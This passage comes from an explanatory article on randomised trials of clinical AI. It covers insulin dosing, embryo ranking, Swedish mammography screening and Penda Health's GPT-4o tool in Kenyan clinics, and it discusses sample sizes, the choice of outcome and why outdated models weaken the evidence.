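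This trial had seven times as many patients as the Shanghai trial, but its result was less decisive. Each woman contributed one yes-or-no outcome, while each insulin patient contributed days of glucose readings. The researchers also compared the two methods' choices for 523 women in the algorithm's group, and the algorithm and the embryologists' method picked the same embryo for 344 of them. The choice of method could affect the outcome only for the other 34%, so an overall gap of 1.7 points would mean a gap of about 5 points among those women.

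The largest of these trials concerned screening, not treatment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. Because the trial tested radiologists with AI, it cannot show how the AI would do alone.

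The main outcome was interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. These cancers show what the readers missed without anyone rereading the mammograms. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41).

| Trial | Outcome | AI group | Comparison group | Difference (95% interval) | Worst result allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
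| Ying and colleagues | Time with glucose in range | 76.4% | 73.6% | +2.7 points (−2.7 to +8.0) | −6 points |
| Illingworth and colleagues | Pregnancy | 46.5% | 48.2% | −1.7 points (−7.7 to +4.3) | −5 points |
| Gommers and colleagues | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | ratio 1.20 |

None of the three trials showed that AI was better on the main outcome. A system that does no worse can still be worth adopting if it saves work. The embryo algorithm took 21 seconds per patient, compared with 208 for the embryologists, and the Swedish system reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do.

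The Swedish trial did find a significant difference in sensitivity, with screening catching 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from more false alarms. The published rates imply that radiologists with AI found nearly 80 more cancers at screening, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped some women, but other tumours might never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts, which is mildly reassuring. Longer follow-up would give better evidence of how many of the extra cancers were harmful.

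### Trials in which patients did better

Some trials have shown better patient outcomes, mostly when clinicians had a computer's help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 15,965 hospital patients. An AI system read their electrocardiograms and, in one group, warned the physician if a patient's risk of death looked high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients. Because the trial compared deaths, no panel had to decide whether the physicians responded correctly to each warning.

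Ying and colleagues also cite a trial in which clinicians using d-Nav, an insulin program for outpatients, controlled glucose better than clinicians without it. The program adjusts doses every one to four weeks. Part of its advantage may come from adjusting them more often than a busy clinic can, which would benefit patients even if each adjustment were no better than a doctor's.

A much older trial comes closer to comparing a program with experienced staff. *An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* (2008), by Poller, Keown and colleagues, compared two commercial programs for dosing blood thinners with medical staff at the same centres. Patients with clots in the deep veins or lungs had significantly fewer clinical events when a program helped set the dose. A benefit in one group of patients should be treated with some caution, because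 the more groups researchers examine, the more likely one is to show a difference by chance. Still, the trial shows that a computer can have an advantage at a narrow treatment task long before it can do the rest of a doctor's job.

### AI support in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence about language models in everyday treatment comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years' training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, but the officer still makes every decision.

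*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. For the main study period, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

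Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). This matters less here than in MYCIN's evaluation, because random disagreement affects both groups alike and tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A preference shared by all the raters, such as one for fuller notes, is a bigger problem, because the tool prompts officers to write them. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%, so some of the improvement may come from better records of the same care.

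Judging from the published figures, raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those who answered in the group without the tool and 3.8% in the group with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the errors either did no harm that patients had noticed by then or concerned illnesses that would have passed anyway.

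The randomised trial that followed, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes more carefully, in 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI support and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

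After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the trial randomised only 103 officers, rather than thousands of patients, which left the groups unbalanced. At one clinic the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at another they had 90 and 585.

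Experts rated the AI group's treatment plans as more appropriate, so Ranji uses this trial to argue that better processes need not bring better health. It supports that argument only weakly, because it leaves open whether the better-rated plans helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an estimated range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But the control group had only about 20 failures per 1,000, so 13 fewer would be a large improvement.

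The tool's effect may also have been limited because clinicians often did not fully follow its advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert recommendations to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those encounters. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, before managers began coaching clinicians to act on the alerts. The trial added no such encouragement. It therefore measured the effect of giving clinical officers this tool more than the quality of the AI's advice, and it did not compare either with specialists.

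### How large a trial has to be

The Kenyan trial was planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula is

patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 2% and 1%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 patients per group. The researchers multiplied this by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. Two groups and a 10% allowance for lost patients bring the total to about 7,700, somewhat below their target of 9,000.

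Halving the failure rate would be a large effect for a tool that officers can ignore. If AI cut failures by a fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 58,000 patients by the same calculation. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that confirming noninferiority for their embryo algorithm would take about 7,800 patients if the true gap were the 1.7 percentage points they observed.

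A trial can be smaller if it randomises only the patients for whom the AI and the clinician choose different treatments, since the others get the same treatment either way. If the choices differ for a third of patients, the effect among those patients is three times the overall effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial needs to randomise only about a ninth as many patients, although it must assess three for each one it randomises. This works when both choices are known before treatment starts, but is less useful for advice that develops over a long consultation.

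Ruling out a rare harm is harder than showing a common benefit. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious adverse event to the AI. When a harm has not occurred among *n* patients, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. For the trial's 4,693 patients, that upper limit is about one in 1,600. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with up to about 250 serious harms a year from the AI.

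Experts can also disagree about whether advice is harmful. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own staff reviewed 99 responses from an early version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that physicians who reviewed 1,469 encounters from later in 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that rate had applied to the 99 responses, the chance of finding no harmful ones would have been about one in 3,000. The cases differed, but the reviewers probably also disagreed about what counts as harmful.

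### Which outcome to count

A trial needs a single main outcome, and choosing one can implicitly answer a question on which patients disagree. In the earlier blood thinner example, a trial that counted strokes and serious bleeds equally would record 6 events per 100 patients a year without the drug (5 strokes and 1 bleed) and 5 with it (2 strokes and 3 bleeds). By that count, an AI that gave everyone the drug would beat a doctor who asked patients what they feared most and withheld it from some. But for patients who think a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke, each bleed should count double, which makes the totals 7 without the drug and 8 with it, so the AI would make these patients worse off.

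The choice of outcome can also determine in advance whether AI can outperform experts. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that a woman with several frozen embryos may eventually receive all of them. Ranking them changes the order of the transfers, so it can bring a pregnancy sooner but cannot change her chance of having a baby once all the embryos have been transferred. Couples would judge the same algorithm differently depending on whether they can wait and can afford another transfer.

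Short follow-up can miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with the referral that confirmed a heart defect. A missed defect that caused trouble only months later might not have counted as a failure at 14 days. Njeri's case alone cannot show that the tool helps on average, because it leaves out cases in which the tool gave misleading advice.

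Trials can still depend on expert opinion. In the Kenyan trial, six family physicians decided which events were treatment failures, which included judging whether a prescription had been inappropriate. They did not know which group a patient belonged to, so they had no obvious way to favour the AI, but their standards still helped define success.

### Outdated models and unsupervised AI

The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. Language models change much faster than that. When Korom and colleagues published their Kenyan results in July 2025, they described o3 as OpenAI's most capable model for health, but the AI Consult tool they had tested ran on the older GPT-4o. A disappointing trial of an old model is therefore weak evidence of what a new one could do. But a new model's higher scores on written cases can't replace a new trial,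 since the Kenyan patients did not clearly benefit from better-rated plans. The problem is smallest when outcomes can be measured quickly, as with insulin.

Ethics committees usually allow randomisation when informed experts are unsure which option is better. This condition is easier to meet when specialists disagree, because a patient randomly assigned to one of two treatments that specialists recommend is not obviously getting the worse one. A group with no clinician is harder to justify, because nobody would catch a rare but dangerous mistake. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, advises patients not to use publicly available language models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

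Researchers have given AI the most autonomy in tasks with limited options. The embryo algorithm chose among embryos that were already usable, and *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a randomised trial in which a voice assistant managed patients' long-acting insulin autonomously. Clinicians usually stay involved in broader care. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which nurses lead the use of the chatbot after heart bypass surgery.

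Keeping a clinician involved protects patients, but it also means that none of these trials tested the boldest claim in the August *JAMA* article, that doctors make a good AI's decisions worse. Testing it would require comparing the same system with and without a doctor who can overrule it.
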